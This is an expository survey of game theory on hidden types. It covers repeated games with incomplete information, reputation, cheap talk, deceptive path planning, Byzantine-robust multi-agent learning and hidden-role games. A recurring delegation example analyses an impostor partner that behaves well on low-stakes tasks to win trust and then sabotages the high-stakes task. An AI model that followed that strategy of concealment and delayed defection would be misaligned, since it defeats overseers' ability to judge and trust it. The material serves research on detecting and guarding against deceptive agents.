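When others are watching, an agent's action earns a reward and may also change what they believe about its type. This second effect, which a lone learner never faces, leads a patient impostor to complete low-stakes tasks. But if an agent hides its type by acting the same way whatever that type is, it can't use its private information. In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out exactly how to resolve this trade-off in two-player zero-sum games repeated many times.

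### One informed player

In the model described in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018), player 1 has type a with probability p and type b otherwise. Only player 1 learns the type, which never changes. Each type has its own table of payoffs to player 1, and player 2 receives the negative of player 1's payoff. In every round, player 1 chooses a row and player 2 simultaneously chooses a column. Both see the actions but not the payoffs. Player 1 tries to maximise its long-run average payoff, and player 2 tries to minimise it.

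Suppose player 1 ignores its type. Player 2's belief then stays at p, so the players are in effect repeating a game whose payoffs are the average of the two types' tables, with weight p on type a's. This is the non-revealing game, and its value u(p) is the most that player 1 can guarantee while revealing nothing. In three of Aumann and Maschler's examples, all with p = 1/2, player 1 does best by hiding its type completely in one, revealing it completely in another and revealing it partly in the third.

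| Game | Type a's payoffs (top row / bottom row) | Type b's payoffs (top row / bottom row) | Average if player 1 hides its type | Average if it reveals its type | Best possible average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide | 1, 0 / 0, 0 | 0, 0 / 0, 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Reveal | −1, 0 / 0, 0 | 0, 0 / 0, −1 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal in part | 4, 0, 2 / 4, 0, −2 | 0, 4, −2 / 0, 4, 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the Hide game, type a can earn something only in the top row and type b only in the bottom row. If each type plays its own row, player 1 expects 1/2 in the first round. But player 2 then knows the type and can from then on choose the column in which that type earns nothing. If player 1 ignores its type, it faces the average table p, 0 / 0, 1 − p. Playing the top row with probability 1 − p then guarantees u(p) = p(1 − p), or 1/4 per round when p = 1/2. No policy does better in the long run. If there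 is a known last round, player 1 can hide its type until then and play its type's own row in that round, when player 2 no longer has time to react.

The Reveal game has the same payoffs with the signs reversed, so u(p) = −p(1 − p). Type a can avoid any loss by always playing the bottom row, and type b by always playing the top row. Player 2 then learns the type at once but cannot use the information.

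In the third game, player 1 earns 0 if it reveals either nothing or everything about its type. If it reveals nothing, player 2 plays the right-hand column, where the types' payoffs cancel out. If it reveals everything, player 2 plays the middle column against type a and the left-hand column against type b. Player 1 does better by choosing one row at random at the start and playing it forever. Type a chooses the top row with probability 3/4, and type b chooses it with probability 1/4. After seeing the top row, player 2 believes that it faces type a with probability 3/4. The three columns now give player 1 expected payoffs of 3, 1 and 1, so player 2 can't hold it below 1. The payoffs in the right-hand column no longer cancel out, and player 2 isn't sure enough of the type to hold player 1 to 0 with either of the other columns. If player 2 sees the bottom row, its belief falls to 1/4, and player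 1 again expects at least 1.

### The concave hull

Aumann and Maschler's theorem gives the long-run value for every p. It equals the concave hull of u, written cav u, which is the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below u. Equivalently,

cav u(p) = max Σ λₛ u(pₛ),

where the maximum is over all beliefs pₛ and non-negative weights λₛ such that Σ λₛ = 1 and Σ λₛ pₛ = p. In words, player 1 can spread player 2's belief over several values that average to p, and it picks the spread with the highest average u.

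In the Hide game, u is already concave, so player 1 gains nothing by spreading beliefs. In the Reveal game, u is below 0 between p = 0 and p = 1, and the hull is 0 everywhere. In the third game, u(p) = min(4p, 4 − 4p, |4p − 2|), which peaks at 1 when p = 1/4 and p = 3/4 and drops to 0 at p = 1/2, while the hull stays at 1 between the peaks. Complete secrecy is therefore optimal exactly where u equals its hull, and player 1 gains by revealing something wherever u is below it.

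Player 1 can produce any spread whose average is p. When its type is k, it chooses a course of play s with probability λₛ pₛ(k)/p(k), where p(k) is the prior probability of type k and pₛ(k) is the probability player 2 should assign to k after seeing s. In the third game, type a therefore plays the top row with probability ½ × ¾ ÷ ½ = ¾, as above.

Player 1 can't do better than the hull because it can't keep moving player 2's belief forever. Under Bayes' rule, the average of the possible new beliefs always equals the current belief. A belief with this property is called a martingale, and it eventually settles down. For p = 1/2, a bound given by Renault implies that the belief moves by at most 0.005 per round on average over 10,000 rounds. So in most rounds, both types of player 1 must act almost alike. If player 2 plays optimally for its current belief, player 1 then earns little more than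 u at that belief. The average of u over beliefs that average to p can't exceed cav u(p). Over T rounds, player 1's average payoff can therefore exceed the hull by at most an amount of order 1/√T.

Player 2 needs to know player 1's policy to update its belief in this way. Perchet (2018), in *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring*, constructs a policy for player 2 that works without this knowledge. Player 2 sets a ceiling on player 1's average payoff for each type and plays so that both ceilings hold in the long run. In the third game with p = 1/2, both ceilings are 1.

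Perchet's proof also covers games in which player 2 sees only a signal of player 1's action. Types can then act differently without revealing anything, if their actions produce each signal with the same probability. An agent's gain from its private information therefore depends on how closely others can observe its actions. If player 2 saw no signals in the Hide game, each type could play its own row in every round, and player 1 would earn 1/2 on average instead of 1/4.

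### Other payoffs and changing types

Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, extend part of the theorem to payoffs other than the long-run average, as long as changing finitely many rounds never changes the payoff. Player 1 can still guarantee cav u(p) and no more, and it needs to reveal information only once, at the start. Revealing it later would not help, because player 2 could wait for the revelation and then play optimally, and the earlier rounds would not affect the payoff. However, the game may no longer have a value. Player 2 can hold player 1 to cav u(p) if it knows player 1's policy, but it may have no single policy that does so against every policy of player 1.

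This result doesn't cover discounted payoffs, because early rounds affect the total payoff. It also doesn't cover the delegation game, where a single final round can outweigh many earlier ones and an impostor gains by waiting to act on its type.

Renault also extended Aumann and Maschler's theorem to types that change over time according to fixed probabilities, which leaves player 1 with less to hide. Gensbittel and Renault (2018), in *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides*, explain that only information about the type's long-run behaviour matters. Suppose types a and b turn into each other with probability 1/3 per round, while a third type, c, is permanent. If player 2 learns whether player 1 is type c, that information stays useful for the rest of the game, but learning whether player 1 is currently a or b helps only briefly. If chance redraws the type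 independently in every round, player 1 can use its information every time in the Hide game and earn 1/2 instead of 1/4.

A slowly changing type also affects when an agent reveals information. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) studies two types in the limit where rounds become very short. If player 1 reveals nothing, player 2's belief drifts toward the long-run frequency of the types, so a single revelation at the start loses its effect. The optimal policy divides the possible beliefs into intervals. In some, player 1 hides its type and lets the belief drift. It keeps the belief out of the others, where hiding would earn it too little. When the belief drifts to the edge of one of these avoided intervals, player 1 reveals just enough to hold it at that edge, until at a random moment player 1's action makes the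 belief jump to the other side of the interval.

Such games can be hard to solve even when they look simple. *Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information* (2014) studies a game introduced by Renault in which the informed player can maximise its current payoff, which discloses the current type, or protect its future payoffs. Any policy for the informed player gives a lower bound on the game's value, and any policy for the uninformed player gives an upper bound. According to Gensbittel and Renault, researchers have found the exact value only for particular transition probabilities.

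### Reputation

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains by hiding its type, the other loses. In other games, a player may hide its type by imitating a type that the others fear or one that they trust, and these two kinds of imitation affect the others very differently. Pęski (2008), in *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side*, lists such reputation effects among the issues that neither uncertainty nor repetition alone can explain.

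David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, published models of reputation in 1982. They asked why an established firm would take a loss fighting a new competitor to scare off later ones. Suppose the firm faces 100 potential entrants, one after another. Each earns 0 by staying out, 1/2 by entering if the firm accommodates it, and −1/2 by entering if the firm fights. An ordinary firm loses 1 by fighting and earns 0 by accommodating. If everyone knows the firm is ordinary, it accommodates the last entrant because there is no one left to deter. Fighting the 99th therefore can't deter the 100th, so the firm accommodates the 99th too, and by backward induction all 100 enter.

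Now suppose the firm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a tough type that always fights. An ordinary firm then has a reason to fight early entrants, because accommodating one would prove that it isn't tough. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, an entrant with n − 1 others still to come stays out if the probability that the firm is tough is above (1/2)ⁿ. Since 1/1,000 is just above (1/2)¹⁰, the first 91 entrants stay out. Similarly, in the delegation game, each additional low-stakes round halves the share of allies needed for the principal to start delegating.

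An impostor that imitates an ally can help the principal, whereas a firm that imitates a tough one hurts the entrants. If both players know that the partner is an impostor, they both earn 0. In the equilibrium with three impostors in ten, a principal paired with an impostor earns N − 2.23 on average. It gains N − 1 in the early rounds, loses 1/15 on average in the last low-stakes round, and loses 50 × 7/15 × 1/20, or about 1.17, in the final one. If there are at least three low-stakes rounds, it therefore does better when the impostor's type is hidden than when it is known. With one impostor in ten, the principal always delegates the final task, so its total against an impostor is N − 50, which is above 0 only if the impostor behaves well for more than 50 rounds first.

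Drew Fudenberg and David Levine (1989) showed how much a patient agent can gain from a reputation in any Nash equilibrium. Suppose one long-lived partner meets a new principal in each low-stakes round, and each principal sees the partner's whole record before playing. The partner chooses whether to comply or sabotage at the same moment as the principal chooses whether to delegate, and everyone later sees both choices, so the record is complete even when a principal refuses. The principals start with a probability of 0.05 that the partner is an ally that always complies. A principal refuses to delegate only if it thinks the partner will comply with probability at most 1/2, so if the partner complies anyway, the probability that it is an ally at least doubles. As in Kalai and Lehrer's proof, a probability that starts at 0.05 can double at most four times without exceeding 1, so a partner that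 always complies meets at most four refusals.

An impostor could follow this policy, so in any equilibrium it earns at least as much as the policy would earn. With γ = 0.99, that is an average of at least 0.99⁴, or about 0.96, per round. The principals only need to expect the partner to comply, even if they aren't convinced that it is an ally. The impostor won't necessarily always comply, because it may earn more by sabotaging some tasks.

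The argument depends on principals being able to see good behaviour even when they have not delegated, which they can't do in the original delegation game. If only one partner in 20 is an ally and impostors plan to sabotage, the first principal expects a payoff of −0.9 from delegating, so it works alone. The next principal has learned nothing and does the same. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the partner earns 0 however patient it is.

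### Telling others one's type

An agent could also announce its type. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't directly change the sender's payoff or bind the sender. In the high-stakes delegation round, the receiver learns nothing from cheap talk, because an impostor would also claim to be an ally. Cheap talk can convey some information when the sender's and receiver's interests differ only slightly, and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) calculated how much.

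In the version that Garrido-Merchán presents, the sender's type θ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The receiver hears a message and chooses a number y. The receiver's loss is (y − θ)² and the sender's is (y − θ − b)², so the sender always wants y to be higher than the receiver does, by a bias b. If the receiver took reports at face value, the sender would report θ + b, so the receiver can't take them at face value. In every equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only which of N intervals contains θ, and N must satisfy

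2bN(N − 1) < 1.

For b = 0.05, three intervals are possible because 2 × 0.05 × 3 × 2 = 0.6 is below 1, but four are not because 2 × 0.05 × 4 × 3 = 1.2 exceeds 1. The three intervals have boundaries at 0.133 and 0.467, and the receiver responds with their midpoints, about 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733. A sender at the first boundary wants y = 0.183, halfway between 0.067 and 0.3, so it is indifferent between the two messages. To keep senders at every boundary indifferent, each interval must be 4b longer than the one before, so only a few fit. At b = 0.25 or more, only one interval remains and messages convey nothing. A richer language would not let the sender convey more, because the limit comes from the difference in interests. An equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message always exists, even if the players' interests coincide.

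A sender has no reason to mislead a receiver with identical interests. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, study a person who reports preferences to a robot whose only goal is to satisfy them. The robot can act, do nothing, or defer to the person, who can then switch it off. The paper concludes that an honest report is the person's best message, except possibly when the person makes random errors in judging the options. If messages are costly, a robot that is certain of the person's preferences never defers, because it would incur the cost without learning anything.

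A sender with different interests can do better if it commits in advance to a rule for what it will report. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 1/2. A prosecutor who wants convictions commits to an investigation that accuses every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. An accused defendant is then guilty with probability exactly 1/2, so the judge convicts everyone accused, which is 60% of all defendants. With a fully accurate investigation, the judge would convict only 30%. The best rule again comes from a concave hull, this time of the prosecutor's payoff as a function of the judge's belief.

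An employment agency could use the same method in the high-stakes delegation round. If three in ten partners are impostors and the agency wants as many partners as possible to get the task, it should recommend every ally and 7/15 of the impostors. A recommended partner is then an impostor with probability 1/6, so the principal is just willing to delegate, and 84% of partners get the task. In the equilibrium without an agency, 7/15 of impostors also complete the last low-stakes task, but the principal delegates only one time in 20 after that. Unlike the agency, an impostor can't commit to revealing itself some of the time, and it would always complete the low-stakes task if the principal delegated more often.

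### Signals that an impostor can't afford

A message can separate types if sending it lowers one type's payoff more than another's. In Michael Spence's signalling model (1973), a type that others value sends a signal that other types would lose by copying. Suppose a partner can choose to undergo an audit before the high-stakes round, and the principal delegates only to audited partners. The audit lowers an ally's payoff by 6 and an impostor's by 24, because an impostor has more to conceal. The task is worth 10 to an ally and 20 to an impostor, so only allies choose the audit. If three partners in ten are impostors, the principal's expected payoff is 7, whereas without the audit it would work alone and earn 0.

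Charging every agent the same fee can't separate the types here. An ally would pay at most 10 for the final task and an impostor up to 20, so an impostor would pay any fee that an ally would. The low-stakes tasks also fail as signals, because an impostor gives up only 1 by completing one, while access to the final task can be worth 20. If the principal is sure to delegate the final task to an agent that completes a test task, an impostor will reveal itself only if sabotaging the test is worth more than 21 to it.

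### Hiding a destination

Movement can also be a costly signal, because a traveller that wants to mislead an observer may have to take a longer route. Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning*, model an attacker that moves through a network of roads toward one of two goals. The attacker's type is its true goal. The defender knows the prior probability of each goal and sees every move. It receives one unit of resources for every unit of road the attacker travels, and after each move it must permanently commit the new resources to one of the goals. The attacker tries to minimise the resources at its true goal, and the defender tries to maximise them. If the defender knew the true goal, it would put everything there, and the attacker could do no better than take the shortest route.

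Many earlier studies of deceptive movement assumed that the observer expects efficient routes and that the deceiver knows this. Rostobaya and colleagues instead construct a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which the defender takes possible deception into account.

1. Call the goal with the higher prior probability the primary goal and the other the secondary goal. After each move, the defender chooses the primary goal with probability equal to the attacker's new progress toward it, divided by the length of the road just travelled. New progress is the amount by which the move reduced the attacker's closest distance so far to the primary goal. An attacker heading for the primary goal then faces the same expected resources on every route that avoids the secondary goal.
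2. An attacker heading for the secondary goal takes whatever route minimises the resources it will face under this rule.
3. An attacker heading for the primary goal follows the same route at first, then turns off at one of two points. It chooses the later point with a probability equal to the secondary goal's prior divided by the primary goal's. Between the two points, the defender therefore considers both goals equally likely.
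4. The defender's rule is now optimal. It should always protect the goal it thinks more likely, and it may randomise when the two are equally likely.

In a small example network, the primary goal has prior probability 0.6 and is 4 units from the start by a direct road. Another road leads 2 units to a junction, which is 2 units from the secondary goal and 3 from the primary goal. Going to the junction reduces the distance to the primary goal from 4 to 3, so the defender protects the primary goal with probability 1/2 after that move. An attacker heading for the secondary goal faces an average of 1 unit on the road to the junction and 2 on the road from there to the goal, for a total of 3, compared with 4 if the defender had known its goal.

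An attacker heading for the primary goal faces 4 units on the direct road and 1 + 3 = 4 through the junction. It goes through the junction with probability 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. The defender therefore sees the attacker go to the junction with probability 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 = 0.8. Each type contributes half of this probability, so the defender then assigns probability 1/2 to each goal. Only the attacker with the less likely, secondary goal benefits from this deception, because a trip to the junction would reveal its goal if the other type always took the direct road.

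Rostobaya and colleagues also tested the policies on simulated grids. On a ten-by-ten grid with the same priors of 0.6 and 0.4, the equilibrium defender placed an average of 11.4 units at the true goal, and a defender that expected efficient routes placed 11.0. The defenders differed much more against each type of attacker. When the attacker was heading for the primary goal, the equilibrium defender placed 15 units and the defender that expected efficient routes placed only 8.3. The latter made up for most of this shortfall by placing 15 units against the other type, where the equilibrium defender's average implies that it placed only 6.

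A larger test used 200 twenty-by-twenty grids at each of several obstacle densities up to 40%. It compared the equilibrium routes with ambiguous routes, which keep both goals plausible, and exaggerated routes, which head for the wrong goal. Both alternatives did worse than the equilibrium routes against the equilibrium defender, as the definition of equilibrium requires, but the ambiguous routes did better than the exaggerated ones. Adding obstacles reduced the average benefit of deception and made it vary more from grid to grid, because some obstacles force the routes to separate early while others keep them together for longer.

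The construction depends on several features of this game. Only the attacker has a private type, and both players can calculate the defender's belief from what they both see. There are only two goals, each reachable from everywhere, and moves never fail. The defender can't affect where the attacker goes, and it places the same total amount of resources whichever goals it chooses. Because the attacker also doesn't react to the defender's choices in this equilibrium, the defender can act on its current belief without planning ahead. A principal in the delegation game can't, because what it learns depends on whether it delegates.

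## How are agents trained to work with partners who may be adversaries?

A team that trains only with loyal members may do badly when one of them stops cooperating. Computer scientists call a member Byzantine if it keeps running and may look healthy but can do anything, including the most harmful thing possible. A robot with faulty software and a robot controlled by an attacker can both be Byzantine. Two papers from 2023 treat this as a problem of hidden types. One trains a team to act on its belief about which member is compromised. The other works out the best play for an honest majority in a group with a secret, organised minority.

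### A compromised teammate as a type

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) extends the Dec-POMDP, a model in which all agents share one reward. At the start of each episode, each agent draws a random type θᵢ, which is 0 if the agent is cooperative and 1 if it is compromised, and keeps that type until the episode ends. At every step, each agent chooses an action with its ordinary policy, but if θᵢ = 1, the adversary's action replaces it. The team's reward and the next state depend on the resulting actions. The adversary knows the types and tries to minimise the team's reward.

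The Bayesian adversarial robust Dec-POMDP can represent an impostor, which the basic Dec-POMDP can't. If every agent is type 0 (not compromised), the model is an ordinary Dec-POMDP. Some earlier methods in effect treat every agent as type 1 (compromised), which leads to overcautious play because an attacker is unlikely to control everyone. Li and colleagues allow at most one compromised agent per episode.

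During training, the team can use all available information, including the agents' true types. During testing, each agent has only its own observations, and the team's policies stay fixed while an attacker trains against them. The attacker then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, so there is always a policy that does the most harm.

### Planning with the prior or the belief

The paper distinguishes two ways to plan. After seeing a history H, an agent can weigh the possible types θ by the prior or by its current belief:

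- ex ante robustness: maximise Σ p(θ) · min V(s; θ);
- ex interim robustness: maximise Σ p(θ | H) · min V(s; θ).

V(s; θ) is the team's expected discounted return from state s, and the minimum is over the adversary's policies.

A simplified version of one of the test games shows the difference between keeping an initial belief about a partner and updating it. Two agents choose between actions A and B for 100 rounds and score 1 whenever they match. Allies always play A. Li and colleagues trained with no adversary in half of the episodes and with each agent equally likely to be the adversary in the rest, so a cooperative agent starts with a belief of 0.25/0.75 = 1/3 that its partner is the adversary. Under that belief, playing A scores 2/3 per round on average, because the adversary never matches it, and tossing a coin scores 1/2. An agent that keeps its initial belief plays A in every round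 and scores 0 against an adversary. An agent that updates its belief also starts with A, but after one mismatch it knows that its partner is the adversary. It then tosses a coin in every remaining round and scores about 49.5 in total.

A player in an ordinary Bayesian Nash equilibrium could also react to the mismatch, because their policy can depend on the history even though they choose it in advance. Under the ex ante policy here, the player ignores the evidence only because they apply the original prior after every history.

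To find an ex interim policy, the paper adapts the recursion that HBA uses. The robust Harsanyi-Bellman equation is

Q(s, ā, b) = max min [ R(s, ā) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, ā) Σ b′(θ) Σ π̄(ā′ | H′, b′, θ) Q(s′, ā′, b′) ].

Here ā is the joint action that takes effect, b is the agent's belief and R is the team's reward. The sums run over next states s′, types θ and next joint actions ā′. H′ and b′ are the history and belief after the next observation. The policy π̄ combines the policies of the cooperative agents and the adversary. The maximum is over the team's policies and the minimum is over the adversary's. HBA needs a library that specifies how each type behaves, whereas this equation needs only a list of which agents might be compromised, because it assumes that a compromised agent follows the policy that is worst for the team.

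Repeatedly applying the equation converges if there are finitely many states, actions and beliefs. The proof does not address the circular dependence between policies and beliefs that arises in other games with hidden types.

The training algorithm updates the adversary faster than the team, so the team always practises against a nearly worst-case opponent. Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges with probability 1 under assumptions that include the existence of a globally stable equilibrium. In practice, high learning rates made the adversary unstable, so they gave it more practice episodes instead. To infer the other agents' types with Bayes' rule, an agent would need their policies, which it doesn't have after deployment. A separate neural network therefore learns to predict the types from an agent's history, using the true types as labels during training.

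### Tests in three games

The experiments used three tasks. In the full matrix game, the agents must choose the same action in one state and different actions in the other. The second task was Level-Based Foraging, the food-collecting task on which Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested HBA, with four players on a 12-by-12 grid. The third was a StarCraft II battle of four soldiers against three, which becomes three against three when one of the four is compromised.

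The new method was compared with five baselines. Two of them, MADDPG and MAPPO, are standard cooperative methods. M3DDPG trains against small worst-case changes to other agents' actions, and RMAAC trains against noisy observations. The fifth baseline was an ex ante version of the new method. An ideal version, called True Type, was given the real types. Each method was trained five times, and then an adversary attacked each agent in turn.

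Under these attacks, the ex interim method came close to the maximum scores of 50 in the matrix game, 1.0 in foraging and 20 in StarCraft. It did about as well as True Type, and without an adversary it cooperated about as well as MAPPO. The researchers also tried random actions, noisy observations and adversaries trained against other methods. Averaged over all the attacks, the ex interim method outscored the baselines by 5.81% in the matrix game, 5.88% in foraging and 25.45% in StarCraft.

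In one StarCraft battle, a compromised soldier on the ex ante team moved forward. Two wounded soldiers retreated as if it were coming to cover them, which left a weaker teammate exposed, and the enemy killed that teammate. The ex interim team kept concentrating its fire and protecting its wounded.

Part of the advantage may come from memory. In the published settings, the policy networks for the ex ante and ex interim methods have no memory, but the network that predicts types does. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of calculating a belief from the benefit of having any memory.

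### When the belief does not reach the truth

Li and colleagues also claim that, as time goes to infinity, the ex interim policy does at least as well as the ex ante policy against a worst-case adversary, whatever the true types are. Their proof assumes finitely many types, each with a positive prior, and concludes that the belief converges to the true type. That conclusion also requires the types to act differently. The types do act differently in the simplified matching game, where an adversary that cooperates only adds to the team's score. But in the delegation game with one impostor in ten, they act alike until the final round, so the principal's belief stays at 0.1 and updating it is no better than using the prior.

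Unlike the impostor, which maximises its own payoff, the adversary in this model minimises the team's, but it may also wait before sabotaging a task. With ten low-stakes rounds, sabotaging the first task leaves the principal with a payoff of −1, because the principal then works alone. Waiting until the final task leaves the principal with 10 − 50 = −40.

The claim can fail completely, even in a game with no fixed length. Suppose that 30% of partners are adversaries of this kind and that each round has a 0.1 chance of being the final, high-stakes one. In one equilibrium, an adversary completes its first low-stakes task with probability 7/15 and always completes later ones. A completed first task lowers the principal's belief that its partner is an adversary from 0.3 to 1/6, and the belief stays there however long the game lasts. The principal then delegates the high-stakes task with probability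 0.22. This makes the adversary indifferent between sabotaging and completing the first task, because sabotage gives the principal −1, while completion leads to an average of nine more low-stakes rounds and gives the principal an expected payoff of 1 + 9 − 0.22 × 50 = −1.

If the partner is an adversary, this principal loses 11 on average in the high-stakes round. A principal that still used the prior of 0.3 would work alone in that round and lose nothing, but it would do worse in low-stakes rounds because it would keep delegating to a proven saboteur. Acting on the updated belief is best on average over the types that fit the evidence, but not necessarily against each type.

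### Learning without a prior

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, assume no prior and study what a team can learn from experience alone. A central controller announces a joint action at each step. An unknown group of agents, the same in every episode, sees the joint action and may replace its own part of it. The controller sees the reward and the next state, but never the actions the agents actually took.

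A policy's security value is the return it guarantees against the worst possible replacements. Security regret is the total amount by which the security values of the controller's policies fall short of the best possible one. Sun and Wang show that it is the sum of two parts. Return regret is how far the controller's earnings fall short of the best security value, and the response gap is how far the attackers' behaviour was from the worst they could have done. The controller can't observe the response gap. They prove this with two one-step games that produce identical records under the same attack. In at least one of the games, security regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, even though return regret is 0.

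Suppose a partner in the high-stakes delegation round has completed every task so far. It may be an ally, or it may be a compromised agent that has not yet done any harm. The principal gets the best guarantee by always delegating if the partner is an ally and always working alone if it is compromised. But the two have identical records, so the principal must delegate with the same probability x in both cases. Its security regret per episode is then 10(1 − x) with the ally and 50x with the compromised agent. For any x, at least one of these is 8.3 or more, however many episodes the principal has seen.

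The paper's learning algorithm aims for low return regret. Over K episodes, its expected return regret is at most of order H²S√(AK), ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps, S the number of states and A the number of joint actions. Return regret per episode therefore shrinks toward 0 or below, even though the algorithm never identifies the compromised agents. But the policies are secure only to the extent that the attackers have already used their most harmful behavior.

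What the attacker can see also affects whether randomising helps. In the 2023 model, the adversary acts at the same time as its teammates, so the teammates can gain by randomising, as in the matching game. If the attackers see the plan first, randomising offers no protection, and Sun and Wang prove that some deterministic policy is optimal.

### Hidden-role games

*Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies games in which chance secretly divides the players into two teams with opposite interests. The minority team knows who is on which team, but most of the majority do not. In the party game Mafia, for example, a few mafiosi hide among the villagers. The paper's other examples include computer networks with compromised nodes and a proposed AI safety experiment in which a chess player has two advisers, one of whom wants the player to lose.

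Existing theory covers games in which everyone knows the teams. To apply it, Carminati and colleagues split each player i into two personalities, i⁺, which acts when chance puts the player in the majority, and i⁻, which acts when chance puts the player in the minority. All the plus personalities form one team, and all the minus personalities form the other. The roles stay hidden because the other players see that player i acted or sent a message, but not which personality was in control. If the minority can coordinate perfectly, a single adversary replaces all the minus personalities.

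A hidden-role equilibrium is a set of policies that gives the majority its highest expected payoff against a minority that knows those policies and responds as well as it can. Nash equilibrium would be too weak because it allows outcomes that the majority could improve only if several members changed their policies together. The majority must also commit first. If the minority had to commit first, the majority could then choose to open the game with a long random password, and members of the minority would expose themselves at once because they could not guess it.

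### Private messages

Suppose five players each choose 0 or 1, and one of them is secretly an adversary. The majority wins only if all five choices match. Without messages, the majority can do no better than choose at random, which wins 1/16 of the time. Public messages don't help, because the adversary hears them too. With private messages, the majority can win 1/6 of the time.

This is easiest to see with a trusted mediator who privately recommends a digit to each player. The mediator picks at random one of the 12 lists of five digits in which at most one digit differs from the rest. If the adversary receives a 0, six lists are equally likely. In four of them, one honest player's digit differs from the others, so the majority loses anyway. In the fifth, the honest players all received 0, and in the sixth, they all received 1. The adversary can prevent a match in only one of these last two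 cases, so the majority wins one time in six.

In general, honest players lose nothing by reporting everything they observe to the mediator and following its advice. The minority can lie, but only by sending reports that an honest player might have sent. If the minority coordinates perfectly, the game reduces to a zero-sum game between the mediator and a single adversary, which linear programming can solve. The players can replace the mediator with secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic protocols that lets them jointly calculate the mediator's advice without revealing their private information, as long as more than half of them follow the protocol.

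This gives an efficient way to compute the equilibrium when a fixed number of players can send private messages and the adversaries are a perfectly coordinated strict minority. With only public messages, finding the equilibrium value is NP-hard. With private messages and an uncoordinated minority, it is coNP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for either kind of problem. A coordinated minority is more dangerous to the majority, but it is easier to analyse because it acts as one opponent. These results don't help the principal in the delegation game, which has no honest colleagues to consult.

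### The price of hidden roles

The price of hidden roles is the majority's payoff when everyone knows the teams, divided by its payoff when the teams are hidden. Carminati and colleagues prove that, in games the majority would be certain to win if it knew the teams, the highest possible price is 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely division into teams. The price cannot be higher because the majority can always guess that division and play as if the guess were right. The price reaches 1/p in games where the majority can do no better than this, such as a game it wins only by naming the teams correctly. With two adversaries among five players, ten divisions are equally likely, so hiding the roles can reduce the majority's chance of winning from 1 to 1/10.

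The theorem requires that the majority's payoff never be negative, so the most it can lose by guessing wrong is the win itself. In the high-stakes delegation round, however, a wrong guess loses 50. With one impostor in ten, the principal earns 9 if it knows its partner's type and 4 if it doesn't, a ratio of 2.25, whereas 1/p would be about 1.11. With one impostor in five, the principal's earnings are 8 and 0, so the ratio has no finite value.

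Carminati and colleagues tested their method on Avalon, a version of the board game The Resistance. In games with five or six players, two are in the minority. In each of up to five rounds, a leader proposes a group for a mission and everyone votes on it. A minority member in the group can secretly make the mission fail, and the majority needs three successes. One majority player, Merlin, may know who is in the minority, but the minority wins if it correctly identifies Merlin at the end. Mordred is a minority member whom Merlin doesn't know about. Percival, in the majority, knows that two particular players are Merlin and the minority's Morgana, but not which is which.

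Five-player Avalon has at least 10⁵⁶ situations in which a player may have to make a decision. The mediator and several simplifications reduced the game to at most about 10⁸ nodes, which is small enough to calculate the majority's exact chance of winning.

| Special roles in play | Five players | Six players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 0.333 |
| Merlin | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| Merlin, Mordred | 0.410 | 0.525 |
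| Merlin, two Mordreds | 0.278 | 0.291 |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival, Morgana | 0.558 | Too large to solve |

With two Mordreds, Merlin knows nothing about the minority, but the majority in the five-player game still wins 27.8% of the time. It would win only 20% if it won the ordinary game 30% of the time and then had to survive a one-in-three guess at Merlin's identity. The majority does better because a distinctive card is useful even if its holder has no information. In a simpler example from the paper, three players, one of them an adversary, elect a winner, and the majority wins if it elects an honest player. If the two honest players have identical cards, they can win at most 2/3 of the time. If their cards have different marks, each announces their mark. The adversary can copy only one of them, so at least one honest player has a mark that nobody else claims, and the majority elects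 that player every time.

The Avalon values assume private channels and calculations that people at a table could not do. The paper leaves open how to compute an equilibrium when all messages are public, as they usually are when people play. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) and *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) instead use Avalon to study language models.

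### Caution about types and about the prior

A principal may want to guard against drawing a bad partner. *Risk-Sensitive Bayesian Games for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Policy Uncertainty* (Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, 2022) replaces the average over types with conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst fraction α of cases. In the high-stakes round with one impostor in ten and α = 0.25, this measure values delegating at (0.1 × (−50) + 0.15 × 10)/0.25 = −14, so the principal works alone, although delegation earns 4 on average. It delegates only if fewer than one partner in 24 is an impostor, compared with one in six for a principal that maximises the average. The paper adapts three learning algorithms to this goal and tests them on 100 random games. When the players all aimed to raise their joint payoff, the risk-sensitive version of a gradient method raised the reported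 average over the worst quarter of cases from −9.40 to 23.73, while the reported overall average fell from 6.01 to −4.21. The figures 23.73 and −4.21 can't both be right under the paper's definition, because the worst quarter can't average more than the whole, so the experiment is weak evidence for the method.

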